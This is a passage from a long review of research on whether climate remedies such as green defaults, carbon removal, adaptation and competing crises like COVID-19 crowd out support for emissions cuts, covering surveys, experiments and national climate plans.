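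Not every fall was significant on its own, but the average effect across the climate comparisons was 0.30 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.37), which is larger than most of the effects in the geoengineering experiments. The public policy graduates showed the effect despite their training, and more than half of them had held jobs that influenced policy.

The default displaced support for the tax rather than just being preferred to it. People could have chosen both policies, but many who would have introduced the tax on its own dropped it when the default was also available. A general reluctance to introduce two policies at once cannot explain this, since offering a default for retirement savings did not change support for the carbon tax. Single-action bias does not fit well either. It should make people who had already approved the tax lose interest in the default, but about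 86 percent supported the default whichever policy came first.

Participants probably overestimated what the default could do. On average they rated it as at least as effective as the tax, which would cut emissions much more. In the final experiment, the researchers told one group that the default would have only a small effect on total emissions. In that group, 72 percent supported the tax, compared with 60 percent of people who had decided on the default without this information. Another group learned that the government could use revenue from the carbon tax to lower other taxes, and 73 percent of that group supported the carbon tax. Neither message reduced support for the default. The initial drop in support for the tax, from 70 to 60 percent, was only marginally significant in this experiment (p = 0.064), but both increases from 60 percent were significant.

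In the experiment with the retirement default, 45 percent of people who read about the green default but could not choose it supported the tax, about the same as the 44 percent among people who read about retirement savings. Support fell to 26 percent only when people could choose the green default. In most of the geoengineering and adaptation experiments, participants read about a remedy but could not choose it in place of mitigation, so those experiments may have missed crowding out that appears only when people have that choice.

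### Reminders of what people already do

After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. Werfel used it to test whether people who feel they have done their part want less from the government. The experiments, reported in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), had more than 14,000 participants. Some first filled out a checklist of the energy-saving steps they had taken, then gave their view of a higher tax on carbon emissions. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, they were about 13 percent less likely to support the tax than people who had not filled out the checklist. They also gave energy and the environment a lower national priority.

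The effect was larger among people who had done more, and it did not depend on political ideology. Werfel told Stanford (2017) that people who felt they had done enough "said that the government shouldn't make them do more". This differs from the mistake in the default experiments, because people in Japan only had to think it was someone else's turn to act, not that switching off lights would solve climate change.

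Follow-up surveys used a weaker reminder. People who reported recycling something in the past week were also less inclined to support the tax, but the difference was not significant. Among those who considered recycling important, the difference was 15 percent.

Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, adapted the checklist for the United States. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed answers from 3,182 people in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and nearby areas. Some ticked off common habits such as using low-energy bulbs, some also wrote a sentence or two about how these habits related to their values, and the rest did neither. Everyone then rated a state carbon tax of 50 dollars a ton. Half read a description stressing that the average consumer would pay about 60 dollars more a month, while the others read one stressing that polluting industries would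 pay.

The checklist reduced support for the tax only when the costs fell on individuals and people had not written about their values. The Japanese result therefore held in the United States only under these two conditions. People who had connected their habits to their values became more supportive of the tax, even when it would cost them money. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) recommends presenting small actions as steps towards the larger goal of limiting climate change, which fits this pattern.

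Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown again found crowding out, this time in New Zealand. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) reported that having people in the agricultural sector think about cheap ways to reduce their own emissions lowered support for national climate policy. The Norwegian mitigation video also described something farmers could do themselves, yet support did not fall. That video showed what widespread adoption could achieve, which may have made cover crops seem like part of a common effort.

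Stanford's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* (2025) describes a US experiment in which people learned which personal choices do most for the climate, such as skipping long flights or eating less meat. They became more committed to these choices but less willing to vote or protest for climate action. These choices were neither trivial nor especially easy, so crowding out may depend as much on whom people hold responsible as on how little effort a remedy takes.

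### A failure to reproduce crowding out

Some researchers think remedies compete for people's limited attention. *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2022) argues that behavioural scientists have concentrated on changing individuals and should consider how this affects efforts to change the system through taxes or regulation. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues tested this idea in five experiments, reported in *Costly Distractions*. People who had seen a set of individual remedies later proposed more individual remedies, held individuals more responsible and rated systemic measures as less effective.

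*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) built on that design and did not find the effect. In the first experiment, 303 people in Iran and 308 Australian students rated ten climate policies, which were mostly individual measures for some participants and mostly systemic ones for others. In the second, about 625 Australian adults each either rated only individual measures, rated only systemic measures or took a science quiz. In both experiments, people who had seen mainly individual measures supported government policies as strongly as the others did.

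The second experiment was large enough to make this informative. With about 208 people per group, it had roughly an 86 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, the average in the default experiments. The first experiment had groups about half that size, so its chance was only slightly better than even. Differences between countries may explain part of the disagreement with *Costly Distractions*. The Iranian participants were recruited through social media and the first Australian group consisted of students, so neither sample was representative of its country.

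Ghasemi and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on the green default. Their participants judged how effective individual measures were, but could not introduce one in place of a tax. Werfel's participants could not do this either, but they had already made an effort to save energy. Crowding out has been most consistent when people could choose the easier measure, has sometimes appeared when they remembered having already acted, and has been rare when they only read about adaptation. These differences in situation may explain the mixed results, but no experiment has yet compared all three directly, and they don't account for *Costly Distractions*, where seeing a list was enough to cause crowding out. If the explanation is broadly right, crowding out should be a greater danger in a cabinet meeting, where ministers can adopt the easier measure and drop the harder one, than among people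 reading the news.

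## Panel surveys and natural experiments on competing worries

A recession or a pandemic does not slow climate change, so if it weakens support for mitigation, it probably does so by competing for money, worry or attention. Researchers can study this by treating the recession or pandemic as a natural experiment, in which an event outside their control suddenly gives people something new to worry about. The most informative studies use panel surveys, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after the event.

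### Climate concern after the 2008 financial crisis

Concern about the climate fell in many Western countries in the late 2000s, as the financial crisis struck. In the United States, the share of people who considered climate change a very serious issue dropped from 47 percent in 2006 to 35 percent in 2009, according to Pew Research Center figures that Ekinci and Van Lange cite. One simple explanation was the finite pool of worry, the idea that people worried about their jobs had less worry left for the climate.

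Several studies seemed to confirm this. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in a US state, its residents became less likely to say that global warming was happening and less supportive of government action on it. But most of these studies surveyed different people each time. Kenny (2017), in *Environmental protection preferences under strain*, lists other changes in the same years that could have lowered concern. The media covered the climate less and gave sceptics more space, political parties in some countries moved further apart on the issue, and the public may have grown tired of it.

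A panel survey can separate some of these explanations. If economic worry drives out environmental concern, the people who see the economy getting worse should be the ones who lose interest in the environment. Kenny tested this with 623 New Zealanders who placed themselves on the same seven-point scale in 2002, 2005 and late 2008. The scale ran from safeguarding incomes first to protecting the environment even if that meant much lower incomes. The first two surveys took place during a long boom, and the third soon after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

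Neither people's changing views of the national economy nor changes in their household finances explained the fall in the priority they gave to the environment. But the panel had lost almost two-thirds of its original members by 2008, and the 2002 and 2005 questionnaires contained a labelling mistake, although Kenny gives reasons to think people understood the question. Because the method compares more pessimistic people with less pessimistic ones, it would also miss an effect that was the same for everyone, such as news from Wall Street alarming all New Zealanders equally.

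Mildenberger and Leiserowitz reached a similar result in the United States, where they surveyed 1,043 people in 2008 and again in 2011. People whose finances or local economy had suffered were not clearly more likely to stop believing in climate change or to give climate policy a lower priority. The decline in belief tracked political cues, the signals that politicians send to their supporters, more closely than economic hardship. During the pandemic downturn, Leiserowitz told E&E News (*Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?*) that climate attitudes would probably hold steady while voters' attention moved to the economy.

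### The same people before and during the pandemic

COVID-19 was a better test than the recession because it arrived within weeks, made people fear for their health as well as their income, and was not caused by climate policy.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into lockdown (*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, 2021). On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale, or 0.09 standard deviations. People also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and humans were causing it. With this many people answering twice, the survey could detect a shift of less than a tenth of a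 standard deviation, so it rules out a large fall in perceived seriousness.

Evensen and colleagues also asked whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. For the UK, 43 percent chose COVID-19 and 42 percent chose climate change. For the world, 33 percent chose COVID-19 and 55 percent chose climate change.

The survey has two limitations. It measured how serious people thought climate change was, and that judgement may stay the same while worry fades. The 14 months between the surveys also included mass climate protests, the Australian wildfires and a new UK law on net-zero emissions, which might have raised concern and hidden a fall. Evensen and colleagues doubt that these events had this effect, because few people in the sample had any personal contact with the protests, and views of climate change changed no differently among people who had heard about the events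 than among those who had not.

The Norwegian evidence fills the first gap because the survey question was about worry itself. *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,998 Norwegians from January 2020, before the virus reached the country, to January 2021. Their worry about climate change fell by a small but statistically significant amount. In the full samples, which include people who answered only once, average worry fell from 3.48 to 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 0.08 standard deviations.

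Gregersen and colleagues also asked 2,065 of these people how much they worried that they or a family member would catch the virus. Hardly anyone in Norway can have worried about this in January 2020, so the answers a year later are a fair guide to how much new worry each person had acquired. People with more new worry had not lost more of their worry about the climate. People born in 1980 or later showed no significant fall in climate worry, although they were about as worried about infection as most older people. Both results count against the finite pool of worry as an explanation for the fall, although the fall alone would fit it.

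This is the most direct test of displacement in any of the pandemic surveys, and the result went against the hypothesis. It was a limited test, however, because most people worried little about catching the virus themselves and the questions did not cover jobs, loneliness or the economy. The change in climate worry is also the difference between two answers to a single question, and random variation in those answers would make any real link look weaker than it is.

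*COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion using another British panel, the British Election Study. Between November 2019 and June 2020, respondents moved about a quarter of a point towards growth on a scale from 0 (economic growth should have priority) to 10 (the environment should). The share who named the climate or the environment as the most important issue facing the country fell by about 0.8 percentage points.

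Both surveys ended in the same month in the same country, so the type of question probably explains most of the disagreement between their results. A person can name only one most important issue, so someone who named climate change in November and the pandemic in June may have been just as worried about the climate as before. The other question requires a trade-off, as the German experiment with 10 euros did. It makes sense for people to care more about saving the economy when it is collapsing, even if their concern for the environment has not changed.

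The differences between groups also suggest that financial concerns explain the shift better than exhausted worry does. People who kept their jobs moved towards prioritising growth, while those who were unemployed both before and during the outbreak moved towards prioritising the environment, even though they presumably had many worries too. Beiser-McGrath suggests that the shift came from people who wanted to keep what they had. People who had felt secure about their living costs and then became worried about them moved strongly towards growth. These results are evidence that a severe economic shock can lower the environment's priority relative to the economy, which matters when a government has to choose between them, but they are weaker evidence that people stopped worrying about climate change.

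### Why climate tweets fell while worry held steady

Attention to climate change on Twitter, by contrast, fell sharply. Evensen and colleagues also collected almost 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent between March 2019 and February 2020 to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020. Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5 percent of the total in the second period, too few to have caused this fall just by diluting the rest.

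Americans lost interest in a similar way. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted every link that US Facebook users shared from August 2019 to December 2020. They shared 80 percent fewer links about climate change as COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires, and then dropped again.

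Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China by surveying people and tracking Twitter and the news. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. A large panel of Americans showed the same pattern. Sisco and colleagues conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

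People can pay less attention to climate change without becoming less worried about it. They have limited time to read and post, and news about a lockdown fills some of it. Worry doesn't take up time in this way. People can remain worried about the climate without thinking about it until something, such as a survey question, brings it to mind. The surveys therefore show that people were still worried when asked, but not that they spent much time worrying. People who rarely think about their worry may also put little pressure on a government, since politicians hear more from those who write, march or complain.

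Other researchers think Twitter does show a fall in worry. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022) examined tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021. On days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people posted fewer of these tweets, and those tweets were less negative and contained less fear and anger. This happened even though more people were using Twitter in 2020 and 2021 and wildfires were burning a larger area of the United States. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) lists the study among the evidence for the finite pool of worry hypothesis.

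The drop in fearful language is harder to explain by attention alone, but a change in who was tweeting could have caused it. Suppose anxious users normally post 40 fearful climate tweets a day, while companies and research institutes post 60 neutral ones. When COVID-19 cases surge, the anxious users write about the virus instead and post only 10 fearful climate tweets, while the institutions post 50 neutral ones. The fearful share drops from 40 percent to about 17 percent, even though nobody has become less worried about the climate. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and ask them how they felt.

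*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) repeats the analysis with three different word lists and accounts for media coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 US election. Fear and anxiety again fell as COVID-19 surged, so the result does not depend on one method of scoring words. The link was strongest in 2020 and weaker in each of the next two years. Both hypotheses would predict this if the virus became less alarming and less newsworthy as people got used to it.

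### Comparisons across people and within a person

Many studies find that people who worry more about one threat also worry more about another. In Norway, people who were more worried about COVID-19 infection were somewhat more worried about climate change, with a correlation of about 0.2 for worry about family members becoming infected. Researchers often treat such correlations as evidence against the finite pool of worry and for affect generalization, but the correlations are weak evidence for either conclusion.

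In a hypothetical example, three people rate their worries from 0 to 10. Each has a limited capacity for worry, so every four points of new worry about a virus remove one point of worry about the climate.

| Person | Climate worry before the virus | Worry about the virus | Climate worry during the outbreak | Change in climate worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
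| Anxious | 9 | 8 | 7 | −2 |

In a survey taken during the outbreak, the person most worried about the virus would also be the most worried about the climate. The two worries are strongly correlated because some people are more anxious than others about everything. This hides the fact that worry about the virus has displaced some worry about the climate in all three people. The displacement appears only in the last column, where the person who became most worried about the virus has lost the most worry about the climate.

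Conversely, a negative correlation across people does not show that one worry pushed out the other. The Argentine farmers who worried more about politics worried less about the climate, but they may have had different interests from the other farmers.

Panel surveys avoid both mistakes by comparing each person with the same person at an earlier date, which removes the effect of lasting differences in temperament. But if climate worry falls between two dates, any event in between could be the cause. It helps to check, as Gregersen and colleagues did, whether climate worry fell more among people who had become more worried about the new problem.

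In the autumn of 2023, a Kyiv institute telephoned 2,014 adults in government-controlled Ukraine. Błaszczyk and Dyczek compared how much respondents said the war had changed their lives with how worried they were about experiencing extreme weather linked to climate change in the next three years. Just over half said the war had changed their lives completely. Of this group, 56 percent were highly worried about such weather, compared with 44 percent of those who reported the least impact. After adjustment for age, gender and region, the odds of high rather than low worry were 2.35 times as great in the most affected group.

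Błaszczyk and Dyczek interpret this as evidence that a severe crisis makes people more aware of other dangers. They may be right, but the result comes from comparing different people at a single moment, and they acknowledge that they have no data from before the war. An anxious person may rate both the war's impact and the danger from the weather highly. The war could also have reduced everyone's climate worry while leaving the most anxious people still the most worried. And someone whose roof or power supply the war has damaged has a good reason to fear a storm more than before, which would be neither displacement nor a spread of emotion.

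Nearly half of all respondents were highly worried about the climate in the second year of a full-scale invasion. This rules out an extreme version of the finite pool of worry, in which people in mortal danger have no worry left for the climate.

### Experiments that raised worry about the pandemic

Ekinci and Van Lange tested the finite pool of worry against affect generalization using random assignment, which also deals with differences in temperament. In May 2021, they had 402 British adults read either a gloomy text about the health and economic threats of COVID-19 or a text about the history of doors. Those who read about COVID-19 also wrote about what worried them most in the pandemic. Everyone then said how much of a possible £10 bonus they would give to an environmental charity to help limit climate change, and how willing they were to act in environmentally friendly ways.

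The gloomy text raised anxiety from 36 to 47 on a scale from 0 to 100 but had almost no effect on anything else. The two groups' donations differed by 5 pence on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 56 pence to a rise of 65 pence. Intentions to act differed by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and the interval excludes a fall of more than about 0.1 points. In a second experiment, with 400 people, the same text did not change willingness to help refugees either.

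The results supported neither hypothesis, since the extra worry neither reduced concern for other causes nor increased it. People who felt closer to the pandemic gave more to the environmental charity, as did those who were more anxious after reading, but these are again comparisons across people. The experiment also began more than a year into the pandemic, when even those who read the text about doors already had worries about COVID-19. It therefore tested the effect of adding slightly to an existing worry rather than introducing a new one.

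Facts about the pandemic had no more effect on environmental concern than a gloomy article did. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) describes an experiment in which Berazneva and colleagues told young American adults about the true health and economic effects of COVID-19 in their states. This information did not crowd out their environmental concerns.

### Support for climate policy during other crises

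Worry matters to policy mainly if it changes what people will support. In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, two experiments tested whether it does, with opposite conclusions.

LMU Munich's news release *Climate policy* (2024) presents a survey experiment as evidence that current crises weaken support for climate action. Philipp Genschel, Julian Limberg and Laura Seelkopf asked more than 21,000 people in 17 European countries whether they supported taxes on fossil fuels. Just before the question, most respondents read a randomly chosen version of a short statement about climate change.

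| What people read before the question | Share who supported fuel taxes |
|---|---|
| Nothing about any crisis | About 28% |
| Climate change | About 40% |
| Climate change, with its long and uncertain time horizon | About 37% |
| Climate change and COVID-19 | About 30% |
| Climate change and Russian military aggression | About 30% |

A reminder of climate change raised support by almost 12 percentage points, and mentioning another crisis removed nearly all of that gain. Mentioning the war had about the same effect as mentioning COVID-19, even though the war had pushed up fuel prices, so higher energy prices don't explain the loss well. The loss was also no larger among people who considered themselves poorer. People who already saw climate change as one of their country's most pressing issues were somewhat less distracted.

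The other crises cancelled the benefit of a climate message, but they did not push support below the 28 percent found without one. The researchers argue that this starting point is low because other crises are always competing with the climate. The study could not test that explanation because it had no group that read only about COVID-19 or only about Russia.

In the second experiment of *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans’ willingness to support climate measures*, Rinscheid and Koos (2023) asked 5,438 people to imagine the coming autumn. One group imagined that the war had worsened, with no more raw materials from Russia and a drastic rise in prices. Another imagined a dangerous new virus variant and restrictions in all areas of life. A third imagined both, and a fourth imagined that the war was over and the pandemic mostly under control. All four groups then rated, from 1 to 7,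 their willingness to bear higher costs and give up personal freedoms to limit climate change.

The war scenario did not significantly change either answer. The COVID-19 scenario raised willingness to pay by 0.13 points and willingness to give up freedoms by 0.15 points, and the two scenarios together raised them by 0.13 and 0.22 points. These increases are small, at most about an eighth of a standard deviation. They may also have little to do with worry, since people who had just imagined restrictions on every part of life may have found limits on driving mild by comparison. Still, the results show no sign that a second or third crisis lowers willingness to act on the climate.

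The wording of the questions may explain why the two experiments had conflicting results. Rinscheid and Koos asked what people would do "to mitigate climate change", so everyone had the climate in mind. The European question mentioned only fuel taxes, and the researchers avoided the term "carbon tax" because it would have reminded people of the climate. If a competing crisis mainly takes attention away from climate change, it should have much less effect when the question mentions climate change. This explanation fits the finite pool of attention better than the finite pool of worry, although nobody has tested it by varying both the question and the crisis in one experiment.

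An earlier American experiment can be read the same way. In *Credible Threat*, Bostrom and colleagues asked people about the coronavirus and climate change in 2020. According to Gregersen and colleagues, people tended to support policies on whichever threat they were focusing on. Bostrom and colleagues took this as evidence for a finite pool of worry, but a shift of focus is at least as much about attention as about worry.

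Since 2022, many governments have justified clean energy on grounds of energy security as well as climate. Lindahl et al. (2026) tested both arguments for identical policy proposals in Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. On average, neither argument won more support than the other. But the climate argument substantially raised support among people who considered climate change the most important crisis and lowered it among some people with other priorities.

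Lindahl et al. could not randomly assign people's priorities, so the experiment does not show what happens when someone stops ranking the climate first. It does suggest one way falling attention could matter. Suppose the climate argument wins 6 points more support than the energy argument among people who put the climate first, and 2 points less among everyone else. If a quarter of the public puts the climate first, the two effects cancel out. If that share falls to 15 percent, the climate argument wins about 0.8 points less support overall, and a government that wants the same policy would do slightly better to talk about energy.

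## The record of governments and companies on climate

Voters may keep supporting mitigation while a ministry or an oil company quietly does less of it. Experiments on the public will not show whether governments and companies are using an expected remedy to justify delay. That evidence has to come from emission models, national plans, and what officials and firms say and do.

### The objection to opinion experiments

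*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) concluded from the Chicago experiment that concerns about moral hazard should not discourage research on solar geoengineering, provided the public hears realistic messages. In an online discussion of the paper, the international relations scholar Olaf Corry called this conclusion "a huge leap". He expects elites, more than public opinion, to decide what happens with solar geoengineering. Polls already find that a substantial US majority favours faster mitigation, but this support has not been enough to bring it about.

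Douglas MacMartin, who studies solar geoengineering, agreed that surveys are a poor guide to government policy. But he doubted that people would see particles in the stratosphere as a reason to stop cutting emissions, any more than drivers run red lights because they have airbags. The climate scientist Mike MacCracken argued that a return to coal is unlikely whatever happens with geoengineering, because solar and wind power are now the cheapest sources of electricity.

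Corry replied that companies have sunk money into fossil fuel infrastructure, that oil and gas still bring high short-term profits, and that the fossil fuel industry has better political connections than its competitors. MacCracken and Corry may both be right, because a country can move away from coal and still do so more slowly than it would have without the prospect of another remedy. The airbag comparison also works better for the public than for ministers, because a driver who runs a red light risks a crash that day, while a minister who delays mitigation leaves most of the damage to other people.

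### How a promise of carbon removal can raise emissions

The most detailed account of mitigation deterrence concerns carbon removal. *Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques* (McLaren, 2020) describes three ways that planning to remove carbon dioxide later could leave more of it in the air.

One risk is that a government decides to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide instead of avoiding a tonne of emissions, and the removal then fails, perhaps because the equipment costs too much or a planted forest burns down. Harm requires both the substitution and the failure. If the removal had been added to the planned cuts, its failure would have lost only the extra benefit.

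Removal projects can also cause emissions. Oil companies inject captured carbon dioxide into old fields to push out more oil. For each extra barrel, about 82 kilograms of carbon are stored underground and between 117 and 155 kilograms are released.

The last route, which McLaren calls imagined offsets, is the closest to moral hazard as most climate writers use the term. Suppose volunteers plant trees that should capture 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a company that buys credits for the trees may each feel entitled to emit another 100 tonnes, but at most one of them is right. Similarly, many firms could each reasonably expect to buy cheap carbon removal in 2045, although there would not be enough for all of them.

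Even without bad faith, a promise of future removal could lower the price of carbon permits and so weaken the incentive to cut emissions for firms that have never thought about removal. But McLaren also expects companies that would lose from mitigation to exploit such promises by making early cuts look expensive and later removal look cheap. McLaren sees a precedent in earlier promises to capture carbon dioxide from power stations.

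| Route | Carbon at risk by 2100 (billion tonnes) | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Removal replaces cuts, then fails | 50–229 | 70% of the removal in model pathways replaces cuts, and none is delivered |
| Removal projects cause emissions | 25–134 | Extra oil production and changes in land use |
| Imagined offsets | 182–297 | Nobody makes any of the remaining cuts that cost over $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide |
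| Total | 371–545 | All three happen together |

The more carbon removal governments plan, the fewer expensive emissions cuts they have left to abandon. The low total therefore combines the lowest figures for the first two routes with the highest for imagined offsets. The total equals roughly 34 to 50 years of carbon dioxide emissions at today's rate of about 40 billion tonnes a year. It would add 0.6 to 0.9 °C of warming under the middle estimate of how strongly the climate responds, and up to 1.4 °C under the high estimate.

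McLaren presents these figures as a plausible worst case and accepts that all three routes may be unlikely to occur in full. The calculation also leaves out any way removal might encourage mitigation. Most importantly, McLaren assumes deterrence instead of measuring it. The figure for imagined offsets is the amount of expensive mitigation that somebody might abandon, and isn't based on observing anyone do so. Höglund, Mitchell-Larson and Delerce (2023), in *How to avoid carbon removal delaying emissions reductions*, note that much of the writing on the subject is still theoretical.

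### Carbon removal in emission models

Much of the advice governments get on emissions targets is based on integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy and the climate together to find the cheapest way of meeting a temperature goal. The models give later costs less weight than present ones, so they tend to replace expensive early emissions cuts with carbon removal later in the century.

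McLaren cites a 2017 study that modelled an 80 percent cut in European Union emissions by 2050. In one version, power stations could burn plants for energy and store the carbon dioxide underground, a method called BECCS. With BECCS available, the cut in emissions from buildings shrank from 87 to 36 percent, and the cut from industry shrank from 78 to 65 percent. Most of the 61 percent cut from transport disappeared. BECCS removed about 0.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but almost 90 percent of that replaced cuts elsewhere.

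Global pathways show the same effect. Stuart-Smith, White and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of states’ dependence on carbon dioxide removal*, report that pathways limiting warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot cut greenhouse gas emissions by 34 to 60 percent between 2019 and 2030. The range is wide mainly because the pathways assume different amounts of later removal. They cite several works, including a 2023 review by Carton and colleagues, *Is carbon removal delaying emission reductions?*, for the point that removal reduces the need for emission cuts in these models.

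This substitution can be sensible if the removal happens, as in the two-remedy model described earlier, but it is a mistake if planners are too confident that it will. *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* tested this in a global model and found that the possibility of failure is a strong reason to cut emissions faster in the 2020s.

McLaren argues that a model's cheapest pathway can influence government decisions because modellers think of their models as places to experiment, while policymakers treat them as "truth machines". If so, a minister who adopts a target that already depends on carbon removal could cut emissions less in the 2020s without ever deciding to rely on removal.

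### Carbon removal in national plans

Stuart-Smith and colleagues read the climate plans of 71 states, most of them long-term strategies submitted to the United Nations by May 2024. Many of these states expect to reach net zero, the point at which removals balance any remaining emissions, partly by removing far more carbon dioxide than they do now.

The United Kingdom plans to remove 52 to 58 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050 by burning plant material for energy and storing the carbon dioxide released (BECCS), and another 18 to 29 million with machines that filter it from the air. It would import about half of the plant material. The world currently removes about 1.3 million tonnes a year by these and other new methods, so the British plan requires more than 50 times as much.

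Other countries rely on forests and soils, where the distance between plan and performance is also large.

| Country | Planned net removal by land and forests (million tonnes a year) | Recent record (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 40 in 2045 | Emitted 4.3 in 2020–2022 |
| Indonesia | 300 in 2050 | Emitted 702 in 2017–2019 |
| Canada | 100 in 2050 | Removed 16.3 in 2019–2021 |
| France | About 60 in 2050 | Removed 21.2 in 2019–2021 |

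Some plans are hard to assess. Of the countries with a net-zero target, 31 percent don't estimate the emissions that would remain for removal to balance. Australia's strategy describes BECCS as an option if the technology develops quickly, but its modelling already assumes 38 million tonnes a year from it.

If these removals fail, the world will be warmer than the plans imply. By October 2026, a temporary breach of the 1.5 °C limit had become "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 23 October 2026* (2026). To bring the temperature back down, the world would have to remove more carbon dioxide than it emits. Only ten of the 71 states had a target for removing more than they emit.

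These documents show that the plans rely on carbon removal, but they do not by themselves show that the prospect of removal deterred emissions cuts. Some of the remaining emissions come from steelmaking and agriculture, where cuts are difficult, and a government might have left them in its plan even if carbon removal had never been proposed. A government that could not count on removal might also not have promised net zero at all.

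Finland's strategy is more revealing because it contains two routes to the same goal. One relies on "substantial negative emissions" from BECCS. The other excludes BECCS and so needs what the government calls "extremely stringent" cuts in every sector. The government thus presents removal and mitigation as alternatives, although the two scenarios do not show which one it will follow.

### The critique of "doing both"

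Companies and officials usually answer worries that carbon removal will deter emissions cuts by saying that the world needs both. Markusson, von Rothkirch and Dooley (2026), in *Beyond ‘doing both’*, consider this answer empty unless the speaker explains how much of each is needed, and when. They sort such statements from vague to precise.

Carbonfuture, a company that runs a market for carbon removal, made one of the vaguer statements. It compared the atmosphere to a bath and recommended both turning off the tap and unplugging the drain. The comparison doesn't show which matters more, and a reader could conclude that enough carbon removal would make cutting emissions less urgent. The insurance company Axa was clearer, calling for emissions cuts "first and foremost". The Swiss environment office said that carbon removal was no panacea and that avoiding emissions remained central to its policy.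 Markusson and colleagues still find such statements incomplete because they don't specify what putting cuts first would involve.

They would like speakers to give the relative size of the two contributions, name the sectors that must cut and admit that removal may fall short. As a good example, they cite a statement by the Club of Rome, a think tank, that in pathways to 1.5 °C, all coal burning without carbon capture ends by 2050 and the use of oil and uncaptured gas falls by 60 to 90 percent. They also want authors to name the industries and countries that have obstructed emissions cuts.

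Markusson and colleagues wrote an opinion piece and did not test whether vague statements cause delay or precise ones prevent it. In the experiments described earlier, wording clearly affected the public mainly when a text was very optimistic. Ministers and directors may respond differently, but a company that wants to postpone emissions cuts can probably do so as easily under a careful slogan as under a vague one. Markusson and colleagues concede that better wording will not solve the problem by itself, and they also call for regulation and separate targets.

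Separate targets for emission cuts and carbon removal would limit how far a government could rely on removal. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and promises to reach a net figure of 20 million. Under a single net target, it could cut emissions to 50 million and remove 30 million. If the removal failed, it would emit 50 million. Separate targets might require it to cut emissions to 25 million and remove 5 million, so that it would emit only 25 million if the removal failed. *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions* (Ampah, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also favours separate requirements. It argues that removal could either prolong the use of fossil fuels or bring net zero closer, depending on how governments design their policies.

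### What happened once adaptation became respectable

Adaptation has a longer record because governments have pursued it openly for years. LSE's *Climate change adaptation laws and policies* (2026) counts 902 relevant laws and policies in 35 countries. The countries adopted 75 percent of them after the Paris Agreement of 2015, and 46 percent since 2020. If adaptation had displaced mitigation, as its early critics feared, places that did more adaptation might be doing less mitigation.

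Studies of cities mostly show the opposite. Lee, Yang and Blok (2020), in *Does mitigation shape adaptation?*, analysed 261 European cities and found, after adjusting for differences between cities and countries, that those with mitigation policies were more likely to have adaptation policies too. The link held for mitigation policies that included monitoring but not for mere commitments to mitigate. Lee and colleagues think cities can build on their earlier mitigation work when they turn to adaptation.

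In that explanation, mitigation affects adaptation, which is the reverse of moral hazard. A city could also do more of both because it has a larger staff or greener voters, just as an anxious person may worry more about everything. *Ranking local climate policy* (Otto, Kern and colleagues, 2021) found signs of this among 104 German cities. Some led in both fields and others in only one. Doing well in both depended on the city's size, how its climate policy had developed since the 1990s, and funding programmes.

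Following the same cities over time removes some of these differences. *Dynamism and stasis in the climate policies of German cities* (Otto, Haupt and colleagues, 2025) returned to the 104 cities and found a general trend towards more comprehensive work on both mitigation and adaptation between 2018 and 2022. Adaptation still lagged behind, and some of the less active cities had made no progress. Cities did not generally retreat from mitigation as adaptation grew. However, the researchers judged cities by their strategies, prizes and membership of networks, and a city can publish an ambitious strategy without cutting its emissions much. Mitigation might also have grown faster without adaptation.

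Governments have also spent too little on adaptation to make mitigation look unnecessary. *DeBriefed 6 November 2026* (Carbon Brief, 2026) reported a "staggering shortfall" in adaptation funds. The original fear was about people who feel protected, and few countries have yet built enough protection to test it.

### Politicians, companies and the Gates memo

Open admissions of deterrence are hard to find. Markusson and colleagues observe that people now rarely call explicitly for carbon removal to make up for slow emissions cuts. This is only weak evidence that deterrence does not happen, because a company that intends to delay cuts has little reason to say so.

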